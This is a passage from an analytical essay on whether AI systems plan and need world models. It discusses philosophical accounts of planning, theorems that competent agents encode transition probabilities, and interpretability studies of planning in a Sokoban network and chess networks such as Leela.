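2. Planning is also something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly. A chess player can waste all her time on a hopeless move.
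3. So before planning intelligently, she would have to plan how to plan, and before that she would have to plan how to do that, and so on without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of acts before making a move, so nobody could ever act intelligently.

People do act intelligently, so the assumption must be false. Dennett argues in the same way that a system can't consult a rule before every step.

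The argument refutes only the claim that every intelligent act needs a prior act of planning. It doesn't show that planning is rare, or that plans don't cause what people do. The argument is consistent with a chess player calculating five moves ahead, as long as some of the skills she uses, such as noticing a threat, work without being planned.

One could defend the original claim by denying the second step and arguing that the planning before an act is an automatic process rather than something the person does, so she can't do it well or badly. This stops the regress, but it means accepting that intelligent action can begin with something nobody planned, which was most of what Ryle wanted to show.

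Such automatic processes exist, and some look a lot like planning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates plans for the future, like a vacation, from motor planning, which works out the movements for an immediate goal. To reach for a cup, the motor system has to select among many possible movements of the elbow, arm and hand. In current theories, it uses models to predict the results of motor commands and selects movements that limit factors such as effort or jerkiness.

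If these theories are right, reaching for a cup fits both parts of Carlsmith's pattern, even though people rarely think about doing it. Carlsmith could reasonably say that it only slightly resembles planning a trip. Still, there would be no single answer to how much of human behavior is planned. The commuter may choose her route purely out of habit while her brain predicts and compares the results of every turn of the wheel.

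### Plans as commitments

Michael Bratman, another philosopher, uses "plan" in a different sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains his starting point with the example of someone who wants clean teeth and believes she has to go to the dentist to get them, but may still not go. Unlike her desire, an intention to go would settle whether she goes.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman treats plans as larger intentions of this sort. Suppose a woman decides to go to her sister's wedding in San Francisco in June. She no longer asks whether to go, but she still has to work out how to get there and where to stay. She also turns down a job that would keep her in New York that week. The plan is incomplete at first, and she fills it in as June approaches. Bratman explains that people have such plans because they can't think everything through at the moment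 of action, and because they need to coordinate with other people and with their own later choices.

A person can have a plan in one sense and not in the other. On the day she decides to go, the sister has a plan in Bratman's sense, but she may not have thought about flights at all. Her neighbor might work out the best way to San Francisco in detail for fun, with no intention of going. He would then have done what Carlsmith's trip-planner does before buying a ticket.

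A commitment can look like a habit because both make a person less responsive to changes. If the fare on another airline drops by ten dollars, the sister probably won't notice, since she has stopped looking. But if the wedding is called off, she will cancel her trip, unless she has some other reason to go. So her plan would pass a devaluation test only if the change in value were large enough. Someone who saw only her response to a small change might conclude that she was acting out of habit.

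Planning in Carlsmith's sense probably doesn't require commitment to a plan. Although he talks about executing plans as well as making them, he allows for systems that plan in order to take a single action. MuZero, for example, searches again before each move, and nothing in its search commits it to the line of play that looked best a move earlier. It therefore plans in Carlsmith's sense but doesn't have plans in Bratman's sense. This leaves open whether an agent needs intentions.

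### What can a human standard require?

If people are the standard, planning can't require deep search or a complete model. A machine that looks one step ahead in an unfamiliar game, using a rough estimate of what would help it win, plans about as much as people seem to in such games. Ignoring most of its surroundings shouldn't disqualify a machine either, since people appear to plan better by leaving things out.

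It is less obvious that a human standard can't require search at all, because search models predict people's moves so well. But a model can predict moves and eye movements without matching the brain's algorithm. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (2026) proposes that, in familiar environments, a network at the front of the brain represents each future moment separately. The network's activity would settle into a sequence that fits both the goal and the constraints, so it could evaluate many futures in parallel instead of one after another. The theory may be wrong, but if it is right, a definition that required step-by-step search would imply that people in familiar places often don't plan, even when they take account of where each action leads. Carlsmith can say that people plan without first settling this question in neuroscience.

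The remaining requirement is that choices depend on information about consequences. Researchers can test this by changing the worth of an outcome, as in the devaluation test, or by changing where an action leads, as when a bridge is closed. It is best to do both, because someone who relies on a successor representation can pass one test and fail the other. Even then, the arguments over snacks and the two-step task show that researchers who are wrong about what a person wants or believes can wrongly infer planning or fail to detect it. This is another reason to treat behavior as evidence of planning rather than as planning itself.

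The drawback is that even a moderately trained rat meets the requirement, for one lever and one kind of food. The rat is near the bottom of Carlsmith's scale of resemblance to human planning, while his own example, a trip across a continent, is near the top even for people. We therefore learn little from the claim that a machine plans "like a human" until we know how many steps ahead its choices take into account and which changes in the world it can respond to without practice.

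## Does reliable pursuit of many goals require a model of the world?

A rat that presses a lever to get food needs some information about what pressing does, and a system that succeeds at many different goals may need much more. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, however, argued that intelligent behavior requires no internal model at all. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that got around ordinary offices without supervision. Simple layers connected each robot's sensors to its wheels, with one layer steering it away from obstacles while another made it wander. No central part kept a picture of the office and decided where to go. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that needs to know whether a door is open can look.

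This approach can accomplish a surprising amount. Someone who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls are all connected, without a map or any memory of where she has been. A delivery robot could handle a closed bridge similarly, by following the riverbank until it found another crossing. It would rarely take the shortest route, but it would arrive without anything like part (a) of Carlsmith's pattern, a model of how actions cause outcomes.

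A theorem from 2025 limits how far one can get this way.

### What the theorem assumes

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent has at least two possible actions, and each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always observes which state it is in, and from any state it can eventually reach any other. Real towns violate this last assumption because some actions are irreversible, such as a robot driving into a river. They define a world model as a list of these transition probabilities, or an approximation whose errors have a known limit.

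The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. Goals can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of steps, or to find an engineer and report the fault.

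An agent is any rule that gives an action for each goal and each history, regardless of how it was built or trained. At this stage, the rule must not choose at random. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's probability of success. For example, if the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it with probability at least 0.72.

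Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can then work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the town has a swing bridge that sometimes opens for boats, so a robot that drives up to it gets across with probability 0.7. An observer gives the robot the goal of either honking and then getting across on at most *k* of 25 attempts, or flashing its lights and then getting across on more than *k*. Honking and flashing don't affect the bridge and only commit the robot to one alternative before its first attempt.

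If *k* is 10, the robot should flash, because it will almost certainly get across more than 10 times. Honking becomes the better bet once the chance of getting across at most *k* times exceeds 50 per cent. That chance is 49 per cent when *k* is 17 and 66 per cent when *k* is 18, so a perfect agent flashes for every *k* up to 17 and honks from 18 on. The observer finds the switch at 18 and estimates the probability as (18 − ½)/25 = 0.70.

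An agent with δ = 0.1 may pick the less likely alternative only when it is at least 90 per cent as likely as the other. Here that is true only at *k* = 17, so the agent switches at 17 or 18, and the estimate is 0.66 or 0.70. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action under each goal, so the robot doesn't have to make any of the 25 attempts. The observer recovers the whole model by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

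In general, the estimate P̂ differs from the true probability *p* by at most

|P̂ − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each attempt at the bridge uses two sub-goals, reaching it and then crossing or failing to cross. The initial honk or flash adds one more, so 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. The bound is loosest for a transition with probability 0.5. With δ = 0.1 and *n* = 5, it is √(0.5 / (4 × 0.9)), or about 0.37, so the observer learns very little. At *n* = 51, it falls to 0.11.

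| Depth of goals | Attempts | Largest error, δ = 0.1 | Largest error, δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2 | 0.37 | No limit |
| 51 | 25 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The last column describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one. Even then, the probabilities can be estimated accurately from its choices if its goals are long enough. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. At depth 51 and δ = 0.1, the error for a transition with probability 0.01 can be as large as 0.02, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned whether that transition ever happens.

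The theorem doesn't really conflict with the success of Brooks's robots. They could look at the world as they went along, whereas the robot at the swing bridge has to commit before it can look. Having to commit first isn't unusual, though. The maintenance robot has to choose between starting a repair that may fail and going to find an engineer who may be out, and it can't choose well without some idea of how likely the repair is to fail and how likely the engineer is to be out.

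### Recovering models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action could lead to at most 5 states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then queried them with goals of different depths. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 at depth 10, 0.034 at depth 50 and 0.031 from depth 200 on. For those with the least training, it never fell below 0.155.

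The errors probably stopped shrinking because the agents' own information was inaccurate. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, and an estimate of a 0.2 probability from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03.

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The procedure still worked fairly well because the agents did well on average. However, the researchers had given each agent an explicit model, which it used to compute its choices. The procedure used only those choices, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has. The experiment isn't evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would acquire one.

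### Goals for the next step only

Another theorem in the same paper concerns agents whose goals concern only the next step. An observer can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect.

Suppose the agent always picks the action most likely to bring about what it wants next. Its choices would also be perfect in a world where every action had the same effects, because no choice would be wrong there. In that world the probability of any particular outcome could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer can't rule this world out, so she can't narrow the probability down at all.

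This fits the intuition that an agent with immediate goals only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. A thermostat, for example, can work well without information about how quickly the room warms up. Agents with immediate goals may still have a model, but the theorem implies that good performance doesn't guarantee one.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main theorem to agents that choose partly at random. This version requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin between honking and flashing every time, succeed at least half as often as the best agent, and reveal nothing through its choices. The bound on the error is also looser, rising from 0.11 to about 0.19 for an even chance, 25 attempts and δ = 0.1.

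Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The honk-or-flash goal combines all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible sequences of successes and failures in 25 attempts. In the simpler version, the agent chooses between only two sequences, such as getting across three times in a row or failing five times in a row. Its choice shows which is more likely, and an observer can again work out the probability by varying the number of successes and failures. The proof of this version covers only agents that don't choose at random.

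The extension to agents that can't observe the whole state is harder to interpret. It covers even a robot whose camera shows the same gray picture everywhere, although that robot could never learn from experience how often it gets across the bridge. The extension still applies because the goals are about the real state of the town. After honking or flashing, the blind robot can drive at random. There is no time limit, so it will eventually make 25 attempts without knowing it. Its only real decision is the first one, whether to honk or flash, and to make that decision well, its policy must somehow reflect the probability of getting across.

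Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent can achieve such goals without knowing that it has. If the goals were about what the agent observes, the blind robot could be a perfect agent with no information about the town, and the result would fail. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long. The blind robot also shows that these theorems are about what a successful policy contains, not how it came to contain it, since the robot's designer might have measured the probability and built it in.

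Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, handles hidden states more naturally by treating goals as bets on what the agent will observe. An agent that bets well can use the same internal state for two hidden states that always lead to the same observations, but it needs different internal states for histories that call for different bets. Nayebi also requires good performance only on average over a set of bets, not on every bet.

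Suppose one side of a bet wins 75 per cent of the time. An agent that achieves 90 per cent of the best possible success rate can pick the wrong side at most 15 per cent of the time. But if one side wins 51 per cent of the time, an agent that always picks the wrong side still achieves 96 per cent of the best rate, so it can perform well without knowing which side is better. An agent that is competent at many goals must therefore have the information that substantially affects its success at them, but there is no reason to expect it to have more.

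### What does it mean to contain a model?

Richens and colleagues conclude that a general agent cannot avoid learning a model of the world, because learning its policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a model. This is correct as a claim about information, but it's easy to infer more from it than it supports.

The theorem applies to any policy, however the agent carries it out. If an engineer worked out the best action for every goal and every history and stored them all in a table, a robot that only looked up its actions there would meet the theorem's conditions perfectly. By the theorem's standard, the table would therefore contain a world model.

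However, the probability of getting across the swing bridge appears in the table's entries for the honk-or-flash goals, where the answer changes from flashing to honking at 18. The robot reads those entries only when someone gives it one of those goals. When it has a parcel to deliver, it reads a different entry. If someone rewrote the honk-or-flash entries so that the switch came at 5, an observer would estimate the probability as 0.18, but the robot's deliveries would not change. In a robot that used one stored probability for everything, changing that probability to 0.18 could change both its bets and its routes.

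Richens and colleagues accept that they have proved only that a model is encoded in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. They don't rely on causal interventions like the vandal's because they think such tests risk circular reasoning, since an agent that adapts correctly to the changes must already have a causal model. But researchers can run the test without assuming that a system will pass, and it is useful to learn that some systems, such as the table, fail.

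Earlier work used the word "model" even more loosely. People often quote Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem actually shows that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act at random. The controller might take the same action in every state and still count as a model.

On the better reading of Carlsmith's definition, a planner must have information about the consequences of its actions, and its choices must depend on that information. The general-agents theorem supports the claim that broadly competent systems have this information, but it doesn't establish whether their choices depend on it in the way planning requires.

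### Block's conversation machine

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a giant lookup table to argue that behavior alone can't make a system intelligent. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. A machine stores them all, and whenever a judge types something, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. The judge can't tell it from a person. Block held that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

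No physical machine could store such a lookup table, just as none could store the list of every possible street closure. If the judge has only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn, the judge's side of the conversation can go 10⁹⁰ ways in 30 turns. A table indexed by history would be very large even for the small environment in Richens and colleagues' experiment. With five actions and up to five outcomes for each, there can be 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, ten-step histories from a given starting state, and the table would need an entry for each of them under every goal.

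Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. His answer seems right for a definition. If planning is a certain pattern of behavior, then a robot that produces that behavior from a lookup table is a planner, whether or not anyone could build it. But an engineer who wants to know how an actual network works can ignore machines that can't exist, and the size of the table required is good evidence that the network does something other than look up its answers.

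*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that lookup tables are plausible only in fairly simple environments. It concludes that a system which succeeds in many complex environments must contain a structure that predicts the outcomes of actions, and must model the world continuously as it acts. The claim about continuous modeling doesn't follow. A lookup table would be too large, but there are compact alternatives that don't predict outcomes as they act. The rule of keeping one hand on the wall is tiny and works in an unlimited number of mazes. A successor representation is much smaller than a table of histories and can be used for many goals without simulating anything.

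### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, asked whether a system that behaves like an agent must have the architecture of one. By architecture he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal, though he stressed that all these terms were still vague. *Agent structure problem*, a short page on the history of the question, presents a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behavior *probably* has agent-like structure.

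Garrabrant didn't regard a giant table as a direct counterexample, because the only way to get its entries right might be to have something agent-like work them out. So in his longer version, the agent-like architecture may be in the system itself, in the history that produced it, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. The last possibility covers a program that prints every possible table. One of those tables behaves like an excellent agent, but finding it would take a great deal of work.

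Block and Garrabrant could agree on every fact about the conversation machine. The programmers did the thinking, and the machine looks up the results. The list robot is similar if a route-finding program produced its routes. That history may satisfy Garrabrant's conjecture, but it doesn't help the robot handle a closure its engineers didn't foresee.

Stretching the conjecture's terms can also make it true too easily. *Sphex* wasps are known for repeating a fixed routine whenever they meet the same stimulus, even when the routine has become pointless. One could say that natural selection "searched" for the routine and that the environment of the wasp's ancestors served as the "model". But then almost anything that reliably gets a result has an agent-like architecture somewhere in its past, and the conjecture no longer helps predict what the wasp will do next.

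### What success forces into memory

The 2025 theorem concerns a single, unchanging environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in a familiar one. Recent theorems about memory bear more directly on a system's internals. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out from their own experience which of several environments they are in.

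The main argument starts with two environments that look identical at some point but require different actions there. If the agent's memory is in the same state in both, it will behave the same way in both and be wrong in at least one. An agent that does well in both must therefore have a different memory state in each at that point. The bound implies that if the agent takes the right action 95 per cent of the time in each environment, someone who could read its memory at that point could tell the two environments apart at least 95 per cent of the time.

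They tested this in a small grid world with a corridor that leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm, but in half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent isn't told. A network without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. Choosing an arm at random would have succeeded 50 per cent of the time, but conflicting feedback in training left the network stuck at the fork until time ran out. Three networks with some record of past steps succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time.

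Yamin and colleagues also trained probes to read from the networks' activity whether the controls were swapped. The first time a network reached the fork, the probes did no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor depends on the controls. Once the network had tried an arm and come back, the probes were right 97 to 100 per cent of the time for the networks with memory, and 50 per cent for the one without. The memory also helped predict what each action would do. For one of these networks, a decoder that used the memory to predict the network's next position at the fork was wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the best constant guess.

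So success can require a system to have a particular kind of internal state, which a theorem about choices alone doesn't show. But the state required here is a single yes-or-no fact. A network could store whether the last press moved it the wrong way and, if so, press the other button. Even Brooks might have built this reaction into a robot. A further theorem by Yamin and colleagues shows that an observer can decode nearby transition probabilities from memory, but it assumes most of the model by requiring that the memory already support accurate values for special goals that test one-step predictions.

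The memory results are also compatible with lookup tables. In a town with 20 bridges, a robot that has seen which ones are closed can remember this in 20 bits. It still has to turn those bits into a route, but the million-entry list is enough for that. A proof that excluded such tables would have to limit the size of the whole system, not only what it must remember. Even then, it would have to address compact systems that don't search, such as those that use stored long-run predictions.

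A network that has room for a few billion numbers but succeeds at far more combinations of goals and situations can't have separate numbers for each combination, so it has to use many of the same numbers for different goals. Editing its information about a bridge would therefore probably change its routes as well as its bets, unlike the vandal's edit to the table. Researchers can check this in a trained network, although a network that passed might still not search through possible routes.

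## Can a game-playing network learn to plan without a built-in planner?

Researchers have looked inside game-playing networks to learn how particular trained networks succeed, which we can't deduce from a theorem about what success requires. In games, they know the rules exactly and can check whether a sequence of moves would work. They have learned most from a small network that solves box-pushing puzzles and a larger one that plays chess. Engineers didn't build a search procedure or a separate model of the game into either network.

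### A network that learned Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and tries to push four boxes onto four targets. She can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. If she pushes the nearest box to the nearest target, she may block the way for the other boxes.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, rewarding it for placing boxes and finishing levels. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory that carries over between moves and holds a list of numbers for each square of the grid. The version whose internals later researchers studied has three layers and runs them three times before each move.

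Guez and colleagues wanted to judge planning by its effects. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. They proposed that a planner should handle new situations, learn from fairly little data and perform better when given extra time to think. The DRC did well on all three. It solved 99 per cent of test levels, compared with 84 per cent for a rival design that simulated future moves. With seven boxes instead of the four it had trained on, its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent. When the researchers gave it extra time to think by making the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5 per cent.

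These results rule out a memorized list of levels, but the network could still be relying on good heuristics, or rules of thumb. For example, a rule against pushing boxes into empty corners works for any number of boxes. Extra steps might also help a network that doesn't plan, because they give information more time to spread across the grid. Someone who defines planning by behavior could already call the DRC a planner. But on the better reading of Carlsmith's definition, we still need to know whether its moves depend on information about where they lead.

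### Three conditions for planning

Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. They count an agent as planning if it:

- forms plans,
- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- is influenced by them when it acts.

These conditions don't specify how the agent predicts consequences, so it doesn't need a separate world model. They are stricter than Carlsmith's definition in that they require the agent to put together a sequence of actions. An agent that relies on stored long-run predictions can choose in light of consequences without doing this.

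To look for plans in a DRC, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict what would happen at each square later in the level. One probe predicted whether a box would be pushed off the square and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would step onto it and from which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. The probes did far better than others trained on the raw board, and adding the neighboring squares to their input barely improved them. When drawn as arrows on the grid, their predictions mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

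Next, the researchers tested whether these paths influenced the network's moves. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. A probe learns a pattern of weights for each direction and for "never". Adding a direction's pattern to the network's numbers for a square makes its activity look more like a plan to go that way. The researchers added the "never" pattern along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the pattern for the direction that leads along it. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

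| Route changed | Patterns added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player's | From the probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | From the probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence for the first and third conditions, at least in these specially built levels. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker. In some of the examples Bush and colleagues show, the network first plans a straight path toward a target, but the path is blocked, and the network then replaces it with a longer one. In others, its plans adapt when walls appear or disappear, which is close to our test with the closed bridge. The paths also seem to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in bidirectional search, a known planning method. But these are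 selected examples, and a path might change because some heuristic took effect late, rather than because the network had predicted a failure.

In a further experiment on 1,000 levels, the researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes predicted the player's later moves more accurately as the rounds went on. During training, the probes also began to detect plans at about the time when extra computation began to help. So the extra computation improves the plan, which counts against the idea that it only helps the next move. These results don't show how the network distinguishes good plans from bad ones.

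AI agents have since repeated much of this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of agents a trained network and the research question, but no web access. On average, the teams rediscovered 75.8 per cent of the 11 main findings of the original study, which Chung also worked on. The underlying models may have seen the original paper in training, but other systems running the same models found less than 20 per cent of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were better at finding readable plans than at changing them, and they missed the bidirectional search.

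### Does the network compare plans?

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another DRC on ordinary hard levels. Their probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. Changing the plan was harder than in the specially built levels. They could redirect a box in a chosen new direction 49 per cent of the time, and in at least one of the three other directions 82.5 per cent of the time. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

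They also found that the player sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. During these circles, the plan changes 60 per cent faster than at other times. When the researchers retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, it did more of its waiting by standing still, but spent as many steps waiting overall. Waiting seems to help because it gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push it can't undo. In levels where the first box can block the others, the network tended to push that box about four steps too early, and six extra thinking steps prevented the mistake.

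Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish having a plan from searching for one. A search would have to compare plans, so they looked for a signal for each plan's value, but didn't find one. The network also didn't benefit more from thinking time on levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search, and that it may use heuristics to improve a single plan step by step.

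### How the network draws a path

Some of the same researchers then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The DRC's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels store future moves, and they call them path channels. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel will have high values on the first two squares of the box's path, and a "right" channel will have them on the next two.

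The network builds such a path in several steps:

1. It marks the beginnings of paths next to boxes and the ends of paths next to targets.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend these pieces. If the "right" channel is high at one square, a forward kernel raises it at the next square to the right, because that is where the box would land. A backward kernel does the reverse from the target. Other kernels make turns, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight on.
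3. Obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from running into them. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where paths compete for the same square, the direction with the strongest activity suppresses the others.

The network works from both ends, as the earlier examples suggested. It also keeps its plan in the path channels from one step to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels explains only part of this difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3 per cent.

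The researchers also used the mechanism to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, but when they multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid. This is only one level, but a collection of tricks for small boards would be unlikely to work on a board sixteen times the size after such a simple change.

### Is that a model, and is it search?

A transition model predicts what state will follow from a state and an action. The extension kernels contain part of one, since they encode which square a pushed box will reach, and the negative values encode which pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues didn't find a complete model, however. The kernels only extend a path to the next square, whereas MuZero's dynamics function takes a whole position and a move and returns a new position. The network does represent some timing, because when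 two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a separate "long-term" channel stores the later push until the first box has passed.

The path channels also work a little like a value function, which estimates how good an action is in a given state. Targets strengthen moves toward them, and obstacles weaken moves toward them. But longer paths don't get lower values, even though every step reduces the reward in training. The network tends to take short paths because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects first. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. So the network, like the map robot, tends to take short routes without storing that preference as a goal.

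Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself optimizes for an objective. Whether this is right depends on how strictly we read the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires search and an explicitly represented objective. In one level, two equally good paths were active at once until one suppressed the other, and both stayed active when the researchers cut the connections that caused the suppression. This is closer to search than anything the 2024 study found. But the paths compete square by square, so a path wins if its local signals are strong enough, whether it is straight or winding. Nobody has found a number in the network that represents the value of a whole plan.

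Each kernel is a simple local rule, much like "if the box is going right here, it will be on the next square to the right". Together, the rules work out where pushes would lead on a board the network has never seen, and its moves depend on the result. This is enough to meet Carlsmith's definition even if the network has nothing but heuristics, because he argues that all complex thinking consists of simple steps. It would not be enough for a definition that requires the network to compare complete plans.

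The result may not carry over to very different networks. The DRC's memory has a place for every square of the board, which suits a game where boxes move one square at a time. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Putting search into the weights

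The DRC can use its memory to continue a computation over several steps. Many chess networks can't because they are feedforward, and Garfinkel doubted that feedforward networks could plan.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, showed how well such a network could play without searching through future positions. They had Stockfish, a leading chess program that does search, spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in positions from 10 million online games. This produced about 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken one processor 8,864 days. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. Their largest network predicts a value for each legal move and plays the move with the highest value.

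Computation during training can replace search during play. Every training example contains the result of a short search, and training adjusts the weights until the network can approximate that result without searching. This resembles saving the map robot's routes in a list, except that the network also has to estimate values for positions that Stockfish never searched. Almost every chess game soon reaches such a position, so memorization can't explain the network's success. The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people and solved 95.4 per cent of test puzzles, compared with 99.8 per cent for Stockfish.

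Because it doesn't search, the network sometimes fails to win from an overwhelmingly strong position. Several moves get the same top score in such positions, even if one mates in three moves and another in five. The network isn't given its previous moves, so it can start one winning line and then switch to another. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in these positions.

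Stockfish did most of the planning behind the network's moves before the game began, but the network may also have learned to look ahead inside its layers. A 16-layer network solved 81 per cent of puzzles, while a 2-layer network with the same total number of parameters solved 55 per cent, which suggests that sequential computation helps. However, almost any complicated calculation would benefit from more layers. Impressive moves don't settle the question either. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that found a famous king walk from a game by Nigel Short, but a network could choose the first step either by working out the whole walk or by recognising that the position suited it.

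### Signs of look-ahead in Leela

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, the part of the chess program that proposes moves. Leela normally combines this network with tree search, and the network learns to predict which moves a search would favor. The researchers studied the network with the search switched off.

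The researchers tried to choose positions that simple heuristics couldn't solve. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move, removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network got right. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook then moves to h4 for checkmate. If the network looks ahead, h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though the rook won't go there until the third move, counting both players' moves.

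The network's choice of first move depended partly on its activity for the square where the third move would land. To test this, the researchers made a small change to each board that altered the stronger network's choice but barely affected the weaker one's. They then copied the activity for one square from a run on the changed board into a run on the original. Copying the activity for the third move's destination, in a middle layer, typically cut the odds of the right first move enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The effect was much smaller for most other squares.

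The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, substantially reduced the odds of the right move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could predict the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

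Another experiment makes it less likely that the network relies only on a learned heuristic, such as the motif "sacrifice the knight when the rook can mate on h4", which would also involve h4. Leela has components that follow the moves of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues stopped the components for the piece making the third move from passing on information from that move's destination. In 60 per cent of puzzles, this greatly reduced the odds of the right first move, while blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. So the network seems to use general knowledge of how pieces move to work out what a future move would achieve. The study covers only difficult puzzles that Leela solved, and only one line of play in each, so it is evidence of looking ahead rather than of search.

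*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were poor, though still better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela was about equally likely to choose either of two lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared them.

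The same component carried information back from the third, fifth and seventh moves when the moves fitted certain patterns, such as when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved. Its reuse at different distances suggests a general procedure rather than a separate method for each position. But its role depended heavily on the pattern and on whether checkmate was near, and Cruz acknowledges that the experiments don't definitively show whether Leela was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. There may be no sharp line between the two, since Leela could use a learned pattern to decide which future move to consider and then work out what that move would do.

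### Forgotten puzzles

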